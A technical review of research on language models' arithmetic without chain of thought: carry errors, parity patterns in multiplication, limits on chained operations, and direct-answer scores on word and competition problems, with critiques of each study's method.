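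To write the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the model needs the carry from the other two columns. The tens column adds up to 14, which is 1.4 hundreds, and the units column adds up to 11, which is 0.11 hundreds, so the carry potential is 1.51. Rounding this down gives the true carry, 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

According to the "noisy quantisation" model, the network estimates the carry potential with a small random error and then rounds the estimate down. A potential of 1.51 still gives the correct carry of 1 if it is estimated as 1.45 or 1.6, but a potential of 1.98 can wrongly give a carry of 2 if it is slightly overestimated.

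If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chance of an error is Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ), where δ is the part of the potential after the decimal point and Q(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The first term is the chance that the estimate falls below the correct whole number, and the second is the chance that it reaches the next one.

The researchers tested the formula on 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, with the sum and the equals sign already written at the start of the reply. The model got about 28% of a test set completely right. Errors clustered where the potential was close to a whole number and were rare halfway between whole numbers. With the best-fitting noise level, σ = 0.05, the formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80). At that noise level, the chance of an error is about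 2% when the potential is 1.9 and 34% when it is 1.98.

At the fifth digit of the answer, 93% of the errors were off by one, as the formula predicts. In one off-by-one error with 12-digit numbers, the correct sum was 1,315,288,899,060 and the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. At the first wrong digit, the carry potential was 0.899, which should have given no carry, but the model carried 1.

The fitted noise rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. At 0.25, the formula gives an error rate of almost 5% even halfway between two whole numbers, where errors are least likely. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same clustering, but the formula fit their results slightly less well.

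To find the source of the errors, the researchers also trained probes to read the column total and the carry from the hidden states in Qwen3-4B's final layer. Combining the probe's column total with the true carry got 96.0% of digits right, while combining the true column total with the probe's carry got 90.5%. As far as the probes could read them, the column totals were therefore more accurate than the carries.

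In a further test, the researchers pushed hidden states in the final layer along the direction that separates a carry of 1 from a carry of 2. This changed the digit that the model wrote, and the two examples close to the boundary needed a smaller push than the two further away. Because the push came just before the model chose its digit, the test does not show how the earlier layers calculated the carry.

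### Two explanations for the same errors

For sums of two numbers, a column total of 9 gives a carry potential between 0.9 and 1, and a total of 10 gives one between 1 and 1.1. Noisy quantisation would therefore produce close carry errors, but so would a much cruder method.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models use only the next column to the right to predict a carry. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit is 3 or 4 depending on whether the units carry. A model with this limit doesn't use the units when it writes the hundreds digit, so it has to guess. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B did poorly on sums of this kind but well when the tens digits alone determined the carry. While the models were writing the hundreds digit, probes of their hidden states recovered the answer's units digit less than 24% of the time,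 compared with about 10% by chance.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the scores of Gemma 7B (97% to 98%) and Mistral 7B (95% to 97%). But their calculation treats every total from 0 to 18 as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common total and comes up one time in ten, so the rule should score about 95%. Gemma 7B did better than that, which suggests that it made some use of the units.

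The next table shows the chance of an error in the hundreds digit under each of the two explanations. It uses a noise level of 0.05, which comes from sums of three numbers, so the last column is only illustrative.

| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Carry potential | Error if the model looks one column ahead | Error under noisy quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 + 250 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
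| 144 + 255 | 9 | 0.99 | 50% | 42% |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 152 + 263 | 11 | 1.15 | 0% | 0.1% |

One explanation ignores the units and the other uses them imprecisely, but both predict errors when the tens digits add up to 9 and almost none in the last row, so counting close carry errors cannot distinguish them. Comparing sums like 140 + 250 with sums like 144 + 255 would be more informative, and a large difference would favour noisy quantisation. Even that comparison would only show when the errors happen, not which parts of the network cause them.

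### Multiplication errors that keep a digit odd or even

Bolton and colleagues found that noisy quantisation did not explain Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two two-digit numbers, even though long multiplication ends with an addition. The errors did not cluster around whole-number carry potentials. The formula's best fit had an R² of −1.74, meaning it did worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere.

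In a sum of three numbers the carry potential never reaches 3, while in multiplication it can be several times larger and varies much more. The model also has to find the partial products before it can add them, and a wrong partial product can change a digit by any amount. The formula assumes a fixed noise level, which is doubtful because the noise in addition already grows with the number of terms. The formula's failure on multiplication therefore doesn't prove that the model handles carries differently there, and the wrong answers may still include carry errors mixed with other kinds.

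When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, it usually replaced an odd digit with another odd digit, or an even digit with another even one. Bolton and colleagues call this parity preservation. For example, the correct answer to 47 × 86 is 4042, so wrong answers of 4022 and 4082 preserve the parity of the tens digit, but 4032 does not.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its answer still had the correct digit's parity in 92.7% of 3,542 cases. A randomly chosen wrong digit would match 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one. An off-by-one error always changes parity, so simple carry slips can explain few of these mistakes.

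The effect also appeared on hard problems. In products of two three-digit numbers, most of which the model got wrong, 91% of its wrong hundreds digits had the correct parity. The figure for the units column was 89.8%, but this is less striking because three-quarters of all products are even and the model favoured even digits anyway. The pattern disappeared in the leftmost columns of long products, where 64% of wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, which does look like carrying errors.

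A digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) is easier to work out than the digit itself. In 47 × 86, the tens digit comes from adding 4 × 6, 7 × 8 and the carry of 4 from the units. All three are even, so the tens digit must be even, and a model could establish this without doing the addition. Bolton and colleagues favour a related explanation, in which the network represents numbers through repeating patterns and tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit.

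Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were also close to the right ones, with a mean relative error of 1.1%. For 47 × 86 = 4042, that would be an error of about 44. This fits the idea that the model estimates the size of the answer separately. But any mistake confined to the lower digits gives a small relative error (4082 is only 1% too high), so the low average may just reflect which digits the model got wrong.

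The parity pattern is far from universal:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the correct parity |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% |

The Llama and Gemma results are what chance would produce. Tokenisation does not explain the difference from Qwen, because Gemma also reads digits one at a time, and making Llama do the same by putting spaces between the digits had no effect. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these two models may be too inaccurate for a pattern to show, since answers that are almost guesses would not reveal a method. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3.5-0.8B got more products right than Qwen3.5-2B but preserved parity much less often.

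Wrong answers are also a biased sample of a model's work. If Qwen3.5-2B retrieves some products from memory and calculates others, its errors may come mostly from whichever method is worse, and so be weak evidence of how it reaches its correct answers. To test whether the model tracks parity, Bolton and colleagues suggest activation patching on pairs of problems that differ in parity, which they leave to future work. If the model has a separate signal for odd and even, replacing it with the signal from the other problem should change the parity of the digit the model writes.

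## How many chained operations can a model do before it answers?

Chaining several operations together also makes a problem harder, even when the numbers have only one or two digits. Without written working, most of the large models in these tests become unreliable somewhere between four and seven operations, though they rarely get a single operation on such small numbers wrong.

### Counting operations and serial steps

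These two calculations use the same eight numbers, and each contains seven operations:

- 3 + 8 + 5 + 9 + 2 + 7 + 4 + 6 = 44
- (((3 + 8) × 5 − 9) × 2 + 7) × 4 − 6 = 390

The numbers in the sum can be added in any order, so a network could add four pairs at the same time, then add the results in pairs. In the nested expression, each operation needs the result of the one inside it.

| Serial step | Long sum | Nested expression |
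|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 8 = 11, 5 + 9 = 14, 2 + 7 = 9, 4 + 6 = 10 | 3 + 8 = 11 |
| 2 | 11 + 14 = 25, 9 + 10 = 19 | 11 × 5 = 55 |
| 3 | 25 + 19 = 44 | 55 − 9 = 46 |
| 4 | | 46 × 2 = 92 |
| 5 | | 92 + 7 = 99 |
| 6 | | 99 × 4 = 396 |
| 7 | | 396 − 6 = 390 |

The sum takes three serial steps and the nested expression takes seven. The gap widens quickly as the expressions get longer. Adding 64 numbers in pairs takes 63 operations but six serial steps, while a nested expression with 63 operations can take 63 serial steps.

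The nested expression can be computed in fewer serial steps than its brackets suggest. Multiplied out, it becomes (3 + 8) × 40 − 9 × 8 + 7 × 4 − 6, where 40 is 5 × 2 × 4 and 8 is 2 × 4. This version needs nine operations but only four serial steps, because most of the multiplications can happen at the same time. A model could therefore shorten the chain by doing more operations, but this kind of rearrangement generally fails if one of the steps rounds its result.

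Some evidence suggests that networks can learn to evaluate expressions in few serial steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped transformers trained on arithmetic expressions. These networks pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. The number of passes they needed for high accuracy grew only logarithmically with the size of the input, so doubling the length added a roughly constant number of passes. Ordinary language models may not have had this special training.

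*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes "opaque serial depth" as a measure of the longest chain of dependent computations a network's design allows when it writes nothing down. The paper gives upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. A trained model may use much less than its upper bound, so measuring how many steps it can actually chain together requires an experiment.

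### Expressions with five to seven operations

The most widely used test comes from Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. A program generates expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99. One of his examples, with × in place of the programming symbol, is:

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The symbol // means divide and round down. The innermost product, −35 × 23, is −805. Dividing by 30 and rounding down gives −27, and multiplying by −68 gives 1836. Then −65 − 1836 is −1901. The other bracket, 77 − −56, is 133, and 133 − −1901 is 2034. There are six operations but five serial steps, because the model can calculate 77 − −56 at the same time as one of the other operations.

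Baherwani and colleagues generated 1,000 expressions of this type, including some with remainders, and gave them to the same 13 models they had tested on four-digit multiplication. The prompts again contained ten solved examples and no filler tokens. The table includes the multiplication scores for comparison.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication | Reply prefilled? |
|---|---|---|---|
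| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 98.5% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 65.7% | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 96.0% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 71.8% | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 70.6% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 61.0% | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 92.0% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 33.2% | No |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 77.0% | Yes |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | 31.5% | Yes |
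| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 42.2% | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 69.6% | Yes |

Every model except GPT-5.5 scored between 11% and 62%. Greenblatt had earlier tested four of the same models on his own expressions, and his scores were within about five percentage points of these. How a provider runs a model can change its score by much more. Qwen3.5-397B scored 18.9% through OpenRouter but only 0.9% when Baherwani and colleagues ran it on their own machines.

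The lowest scores, such as GPT-3.5's 6.7% on Greenblatt's expressions, may partly reflect luck, because some expressions can be answered without doing every operation. For example, 12 // (85 × 47) is 0 because the product is clearly greater than 12.

### A good multiplier can be bad at chains

Qwen3.5-397B had the best multiplication score of the 13 models but came ninth on nested arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B were effectively tied on multiplication, yet DeepSeek got three times as many nested expressions right. Across all the models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.4, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both tests. With so few models, a correlation of that size could be due to chance.

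The digit products in a multiplication do not depend on each other, and its longer answer gives the model more forward passes than a result like 2034 does, so the two tests should not be treated as measures of a single arithmetic skill.

If all the nested expressions had six operations and a model had the same independent chance of getting each one right, Qwen3.5-397B's score would imply 76% accuracy per operation, and Claude Opus 4.5's would imply 88%. A model with near-perfect scores on four-digit products would be unlikely to get a quarter of these operations wrong if it did them one at a time, since most involve smaller numbers.

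The difficulty may come from having to do several operations before writing anything, or from the division and remainders in the nested expressions, which often involve negative numbers and are not covered by the multiplication test. In Greenblatt's example, a model that rounded −26.8 towards zero, to −26, would get 1966 instead of 2034 even if it did everything else correctly. Testing each operation separately would show how much of Qwen's low score comes from weakness at division and remainders.

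The single average also combines expressions with different structures. An expression with seven operations can take three to seven serial steps, depending on its brackets, so the scores do not show whether accuracy falls because of the number of operations or the number of serial steps.

Filler tokens can improve scores, which suggests that chain length is not the only limit. Adding a count from 1 to 100 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45.8% to 57.0% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 51.0% to 61.7%, although no open-weight model gained more than 1.5 points. Greenblatt found a similar improvement when the problem was written out ten times, with Gemini 3 Pro's score rising from 53.2% to 68.3%.

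Filler text adds no layers, so it cannot lengthen the longest chain of serial steps in a forward pass. The models that improved must have been limited by something else, perhaps by how much they could compute in parallel. But the benefit may not always come from extra calculation. In one multiplication test on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from receiving any information about the question, and the filler still helped.

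### Is GPT-5.5's score a direct-answer score?

GPT-5.5 got about 99.8% of the 1,000 expressions right. Earlier OpenAI models had improved slowly on Greenblatt's version of the test, from 6.7% for GPT-3.5 to 10.5% for GPT-4, 15.7% for GPT-5.1 and 25.0% for GPT-5.2. The jump could come from a change in the model's design or from training on this kind of problem, but hidden reasoning would also explain it.

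Discarding replies that contain working can inflate a score, but this is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's score. The margin of error depends on how many replies remain, and GPT-5.5's margin of 0.1 points implies that Baherwani and colleagues kept nearly 900 or more of its 1,000 replies. By the same calculation, they kept only about 410 of Claude Opus 4.6's replies, so its score of 61.7% is probably too high.

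The bigger uncertainty is whether GPT-5.5 reasoned out of sight, since the researchers could not prefill its replies. Several checks would help:

- **Token counts.** The record of each request should show no reasoning tokens. This relies on the provider's own count, so it is useful but not conclusive.
- **Response times.** Hidden working takes time to generate. If the delay before the first digit grows with the number of operations, the model is probably reasoning before it answers.
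- **Longer chains.** Accuracy should eventually fall as the nesting gets deeper, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. Near-perfect scores on expressions with 50 nested operations would be hard to explain without hidden working.
- **A forced answer.** OpenAI could run the test internally with the start of the reply already written, which would be the most convincing check.

Without that evidence, the ten models with prefilled replies give a safer picture of direct answering. Their scores range from 11.0% to 51.0%.

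### Running sums

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues looked for the point where accuracy breaks down by varying the number of steps in a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99, and asked for the total of the numbers belonging to certain words. If "alarm" is −31 and "coach" is 88, the answer for those two words is 57.

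The researchers searched for the largest number of words that each model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. When the models had to answer directly, none of Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle more than six. The last two are very large, with about 670 billion and a trillion parameters.

Serial depth probably doesn't explain such a low limit. Six words require six lookups and five additions, but the lookups can all happen at once and adding in pairs takes three serial steps, so the 11 operations need only four serial steps. Sinha and colleagues point out that a transformer could in theory add a list of any length in a fixed number of steps, so models might learn to do much better with training on the task.

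The results also do not fit a constant, independent chance of error on each word. If a model handled each word correctly with probability *p*, the longest list it could manage at 80% accuracy would be ln(0.8)/ln(*p*), rounded down.

| Accuracy per word | Longest list at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 4 words |
| 96.5% | 6 words |
| 99% | 22 words |
| 99.9% | 223 words |

A limit of six words implies an error rate of more than 3% per word. Yet when Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and addition separately, models were nearly perfect at both. At 99% accuracy per word, the formula would give a limit of 22 words. So each step seems to become less reliable when the model has to combine it with others.

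The marking may explain part of the shortfall. Some Qwen3 models wrote a calculation such as "39 + 51 = 90" in the answer space, and the researchers counted this as a failure because they had forbidden working. A low score can therefore mean that a model did not follow the instruction, even if it could have added the numbers without written working.

In another version of the task, the models received one word at a time and wrote the new total after each, which is a kind of working rather than direct answering. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even Qwen3 32B, the best of the smaller models in this test, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation, the models made more mistakes in later turns, even though each turn only required adding one number to the previous total.

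Models could chain far more operations when they wrote out their reasoning in full. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model related to DeepSeek-V3, could add more than 100 numbers in a single turn, and GPT-5 could add 2,176.

Sinha and colleagues also tested models on multiplying 2 × 2 matrices, which are square grids of four numbers. Without written working, none could reliably multiply even two matrices with entries from −9 to 9. This takes eight multiplications and four additions but only two serial steps, because the model can do all the multiplications at once and then all the additions. The failure therefore has little to do with the length of the chain. The model has to keep track of eight products and get all four entries of the answer right. If errors were independent, 80% accuracy overall would require about 95% accuracy on each entry.

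These limits are for models released by 2025, and newer ones may do better. DeepSeek-V3 scored 16.7% on Greenblatt's nested expressions, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored 34.5% on a similar set by Baherwani and colleagues.

### Accuracy by number of steps

A more recent paper, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, sorts the school word problems in GSM8K by the number of calculations in their worked solutions. The next table gives Qwen2.5-32B's results when answering directly. The last column gives the expected score if the model got each calculation right 78% of the time, a rate chosen to match its score on problems with two or three calculations.

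| Calculations | Problems | Direct-answer accuracy | Prediction at 78% per calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 78% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 47–61% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 23–37% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 18% or less |

Accuracy stays flat up to three calculations and then drops by two-thirds, much more suddenly than the formula predicts. The last row is weak evidence because it covers only 14 problems, so 7.1% is a single correct answer. When the model could write its steps, it scored between 91% and 98% in every row, so it could evidently interpret the longer problems.

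The paper attributes the fall to serial depth, but it labels problems by their total number of calculations. Suppose a customer buys three books at £4, two pens at £2 and five cards at £1. Finding the total takes five calculations (three multiplications and two additions) but only three serial steps, because the multiplications can be done in parallel. Some problems in the 4–6 group may therefore need no more serial steps than problems in the 2–3 group. Qwen2.5-32B also has 64 layers, so even a chain of six steps is short by comparison.

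The test set-up may have exaggerated the drop as well. The model could write up to 32 tokens, which is enough for a short equation before the answer. That would help more with a problem that needs two calculations than with one that needs six.

The same model's scores fell more gradually on MATH, a set of competition problems. It solved 45.5% of problems whose worked solution contained one equation and 15.4% of those with seven or more. The number of equations is only a rough guide to the number of steps, since one line of algebra can involve several operations.

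Patil and colleagues varied the number of operations and the number of serial steps separately, but they told the models to write out their working. All seven models got every sum of 12 single-digit products right. Such a sum has 23 operations and takes five serial steps if the model adds in pairs. When each operation used the previous result, most models failed by the seventh step, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 100% on chains of four steps to 0% on chains of five.

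The drop in that last result is too abrupt to come from errors that build up gradually. A model that gets all 50 four-step problems right must be very reliable at each step, so one more step should lower its score by only a few points. Something else probably changed between the two lengths, such as the form of the problems or the way the model presented its answers. A better test of whether long chains are harder than wide sums would give models both in direct-answer mode, with the same numbers and the same count of operations.

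## How many word problems and competition problems can be answered immediately?

Most of the school word problems in GSM8K take between two and eight calculations. Two small open models solve 85% to 90% of them with written steps but only 9% to 20% without. Larger models do better on word problems, and the best models of late 2025 could immediately answer nearly half of a set of easy competition problems.

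### School word problems

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the other asked for only the final number, with no steps. Replies to the second prompt averaged about one token.

They used two other arithmetic tasks with 250 problems each. Multistep Arithmetic has bare expressions with small positive and negative numbers, and Object Counting has questions such as how many musical instruments are in a list.

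| Task | LLaMA 3.1 8B, direct | LLaMA 3.1 8B, with steps | Qwen 2.5 7B, direct | Qwen 2.5 7B, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9% | 85% | 20% | 90% |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 0.4% | 66% | 2% | 89% |
| Object Counting | 41% | 80% | 49% | 79% |

LLaMA's 0.4% on Multistep Arithmetic is one correct answer out of 250.

Researchers have known about this gap since at least 2022, when Wei and colleagues showed that prompting models to write a chain of thought helps them solve multi-step problems. Sprague and colleagues later found that it helps mainly with mathematical and symbolic tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas cite that finding, and their own results agree with it. Writing steps raised accuracy by about 60 points on average in their three arithmetic tasks, but by less than 20 points in the other 22, which include logic puzzles and film recommendations.

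The direct scores may be a little low because the prompts contained no solved examples, which can help some models a lot. But the scores are close to the 23% that *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* reports for a Qwen model of the same size.

Larger models of the same generation do better. The same paper's scores for Qwen2.5-32B, sorted by number of calculations, work out to about 40% overall. This figure may be slightly high because the model had room to write a short equation first.

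*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GSM8K accuracy rose by 58.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-14B and 59.7 points for Qwen2.5-32B when the models could write their steps. Since accuracy with steps cannot exceed 100%, the models scored at most 41.6% and 40.3% without them.

None of these models had special training to answer without steps. Reliable direct-answer scores on GSM8K are missing for the largest models of 2026, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains for them.

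### Reading, planning and calculating

One of the GSM8K problems that Mehrafarin and Konstas print is roughly this: Ali had $21, and Leila gave him half of her $100. How much does Ali have now?

To solve it, a pupil has to do three things:

- **Read the relations.** Ali gains money, and the amount is half of Leila's $100, not half of his own $21.
- **Plan the calculation.** The pupil has to find half of $100 before adding it to $21.
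- **Calculate.** 100 ÷ 2 = 50, and 21 + 50 = 71.

When LLaMA 3.1 8B had to answer directly, it gave 121. That is 21 + 100, so the model appears to have left out the halving. The wrong answer doesn't show whether the model misread the sentence or understood it but failed to do both calculations before answering.

Cheng and colleagues separated these possibilities by changing what the model had to do. The next table applies their four versions to Ali's problem.

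| Version | What the model receives | Correct answer | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The word problem | 71 | Read, plan and calculate |
| Expression with numbers | The word problem | 21 + 100/2 | Read and plan |
| Expression with letters | The problem with $x and $y in place of $21 and $100 | x + y/2 | Read and plan |
| Calculation | What is 21 + 100/2? | 71 | Calculate |

In tests without a chain of thought, Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion made far fewer mistakes when they had to write an expression than when they had to calculate its value.

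Written steps also helped mainly with calculation. The gains below are in percentage points.

| Version | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| Calculation | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 |
| Expression with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| Expression with letters | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B almost always fail on Multistep Arithmetic without written working, even though its problems have no story to misread.

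Models still make mistakes in reading the problems. Cheng and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B got 45.7% of the expressions with letters right, and Qwen2.5-32B got 76.8%. GPT-4o mini wrote the versions with letters and marked the answers. Its marking agreed with human judgements on 94% of a sample of 120, so these scores could be off by a few points, which is too little to explain a gap of 50 points.

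A bigger problem is that writing an expression takes more than one forward pass. In "21 + 100/2", the model writes 21 first, and every later pass has that 21 in its input. To answer "71" directly, it has to find the relations and do both calculations before it writes anything. A high score on expressions therefore shows that a model can work out the relations when it can write them down, but it might not be able to work them out in the pass that produces a direct answer.

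Older results show that a model's expression doesn't always match its numerical answer. *Reasoning in Large Language Models Through Symbolic Math Word Problems* (Gaur and Saunshi, 2023) tested GPT-3 on 150 problems from SVAMP, a set of word problems that each need a single calculation. Without a request for step-by-step reasoning, the model got 65.6% of the numerical answers and 59.7% of the expressions right. Its expression gave the same value as its numerical answer only 52.9% of the time, so in nearly half of the cases the expression cannot be how the model got its number.

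(GPT-3 could write up to 256 tokens in that test, so its scores are not strictly for direct answers. The choice of letters mattered too, with accuracy dropping to 53.5% when the variables were i, j, k and l.)

The two scores were close because SVAMP problems require little calculation once the model has understood the question. The calculations in GSM8K are longer and become the main obstacle.

Cheng and colleagues used activation patching on Llama 3 8B to test whether a model identifies the relations in a problem and calculates the answer within one forward pass. They wrote pairs of simple problems with the same numbers but different operations. In one pair, a person who has 5 of something either buys 3 more (5 + 3 = 8) or eats 3 (5 − 3 = 2). They copied hidden states from the addition problem into the subtraction problem, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards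 8.

The choice of operation appeared at the final position around layers 13 and 14, the numbers arrived at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at about layer 18. The researchers also copied a hidden state from a problem whose answer was x − y into the problem whose answer was 5 + 3. The model's answer changed from 8 to 2, so it had evidently represented subtraction separately from any particular numbers.

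This is good evidence that a model can set up a simple calculation and do it without writing anything. The researchers used only problems with one or two operations, because models often fail on longer ones in a single pass.

None of these experiments isolates planning. An expression such as 21 + 100/2 already contains the plan, so a model that gets it right must have both read the relations and organised them. The running sums that Sinha and colleagues used require no planning, and models still failed on short lists, so calculation alone can cause errors. To measure planning, researchers could give a model a list of simple relations (a = 21, b = 100, c = b/2, d = a + c), ask for d, and see whether shuffling the list lowers accuracy.

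### Can a change to one hidden state replace the written steps?

In their main result, Mehrafarin and Konstas raised LLaMA 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K from 9% to 86% by changing a single hidden state before the model began its reply. The change depends on a written solution to the same problem, and the model no longer answers directly afterwards, so the result doesn't show that models could answer far more word problems directly than they do.

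The method has four stages:

1. The model solves a problem with a chain of thought, and the researchers save its hidden state at every token of the solution. They use a late layer, 29 in LLaMA and 25 in Qwen.
2. They give the model the direct-answer prompt and replace its last hidden state with one of the saved states. If the model then gets the right answer, they label the saved state "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They repeat this for every saved state. On GSM8K, 26% of LLaMA's states and 30% of Qwen's were recovering.
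3. They average the recovering states and the failed states separately, then subtract half of the failed average from the recovering average. The result is a direction for that problem.
4. They run the direct-answer prompt again, rotate its last hidden state to point in that direction, and let the model continue as usual.

Like an arrow, a hidden state has a length and a direction. Rotation changes only the direction. If a state had only two numbers, (3, 4), its length would be 5, and rotating it onto the first axis would give (5, 0).

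The general formula, for a state *z* at an angle θ from the target direction, is:

*z*′ = ‖*z*‖ × [sin((1 − *t*)θ) *u* + sin(*t*θ) *v*] / sin θ

Here ‖*z*‖ is the length of *z*, *u* is a vector of length 1 in its original direction, and *v* is one in the target direction. The fraction *t* sets how far the state turns. At *t* = 0 it doesn't turn, and at *t* = 1, the setting used for the main results, it points along *v*.

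The table shows the effect on the two tasks with the largest gap between direct answers and written steps. The shared direction is an average over all the problems in the task.

| Model and task | Direct prompt | Rotated, shared direction | Rotated, problem's own direction | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 9% | 32% | 86% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 20% | 44% | 83% | 90% |
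| LLaMA 3.1 8B, Multistep Arithmetic | 0.4% | 48% | 82% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Multistep Arithmetic | 2% | 44% | 74% | 89% |

After rotation towards a problem's own direction, LLaMA wrote an average of 39 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 179 in its normal solutions, and 55 on Multistep Arithmetic. In Ali's problem, it wrote that it should add $21 and $50, and then "$21 + $50 = $71". That is a short chain of thought, so the 86% is not a direct-answer score, but it shows that the model can often solve problems with much less text.

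The results for the shared direction also suggest that the rotation may partly cancel the instruction not to show working. Averaged over all 25 tasks in the paper, the shared direction didn't improve on the direct prompt. It raised accuracy by more than 10 points only on GSM8K and Multistep Arithmetic, where written steps help most. The paper doesn't give reply lengths for each task under the shared direction, which would help to check this explanation.

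It is also unclear where the 50 in Ali's problem came from. The model didn't write 100 ÷ 2 after the rotation, so it may have done the halving internally. But the researchers built the direction from hidden states in a solution that had already reached the 50, so the direction may have supplied that number. Averaging many states removes some of this information, but probably not all of it.

Copying can't fully explain the results. LLaMA scored 16 points higher on Multistep Arithmetic after rotation than with its full chain of thought, so it must have solved some problems that it got wrong in its written solution. In one, the chain of thought gave −2 × −5 × 5 × 7 as −250, but after the rotation the model correctly wrote 350 and reached the right answer.

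Even so, the researchers could label a state as recovering only by checking the model's reply against the correct answer. With LLaMA, a typical GSM8K problem gave them 172 states to try, and at least one state worked for 97% of the problems. That percentage is a little like the score of a pupil who gets many attempts at each question and is marked only on the successful ones.

Mehrafarin and Konstas acknowledge that the method doesn't yet work on new problems. They trained a simple model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, and accuracy stayed the same as with the direct prompt. A more useful test of direct answering would rotate the state and then allow only a number. When they rotated the state halfway, replies shrank to an average of five tokens for LLaMA and three for Qwen, but they report accuracy at that setting only as an average over all 25 tasks.

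### Competition problems

Competition problems usually need an idea as well as a calculation. The broadest set of direct-answer scores comes from *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, for which Greenblatt put together 907 mostly easy problems. About 600 are from MATHCOUNTS, a US competition for middle-school pupils, and about 250 are from Hungarian secondary-school competitions. Around 40 come from a recent HMMT, a more difficult US tournament.

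The table gives scores for 14 of the 21 models he tested, with nested arithmetic from the same post for comparison.

| Model | Competition problems | Same problems, each shown five times | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1% | 39.4% | 36.8% |
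| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 35.3% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.2% | 29.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.3% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 19.1% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 11.4% | 6.7% |

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, and about half as many when it answered immediately. Greenblatt thinks that 2% or more of his answer key may be wrong, which would lower every score slightly.

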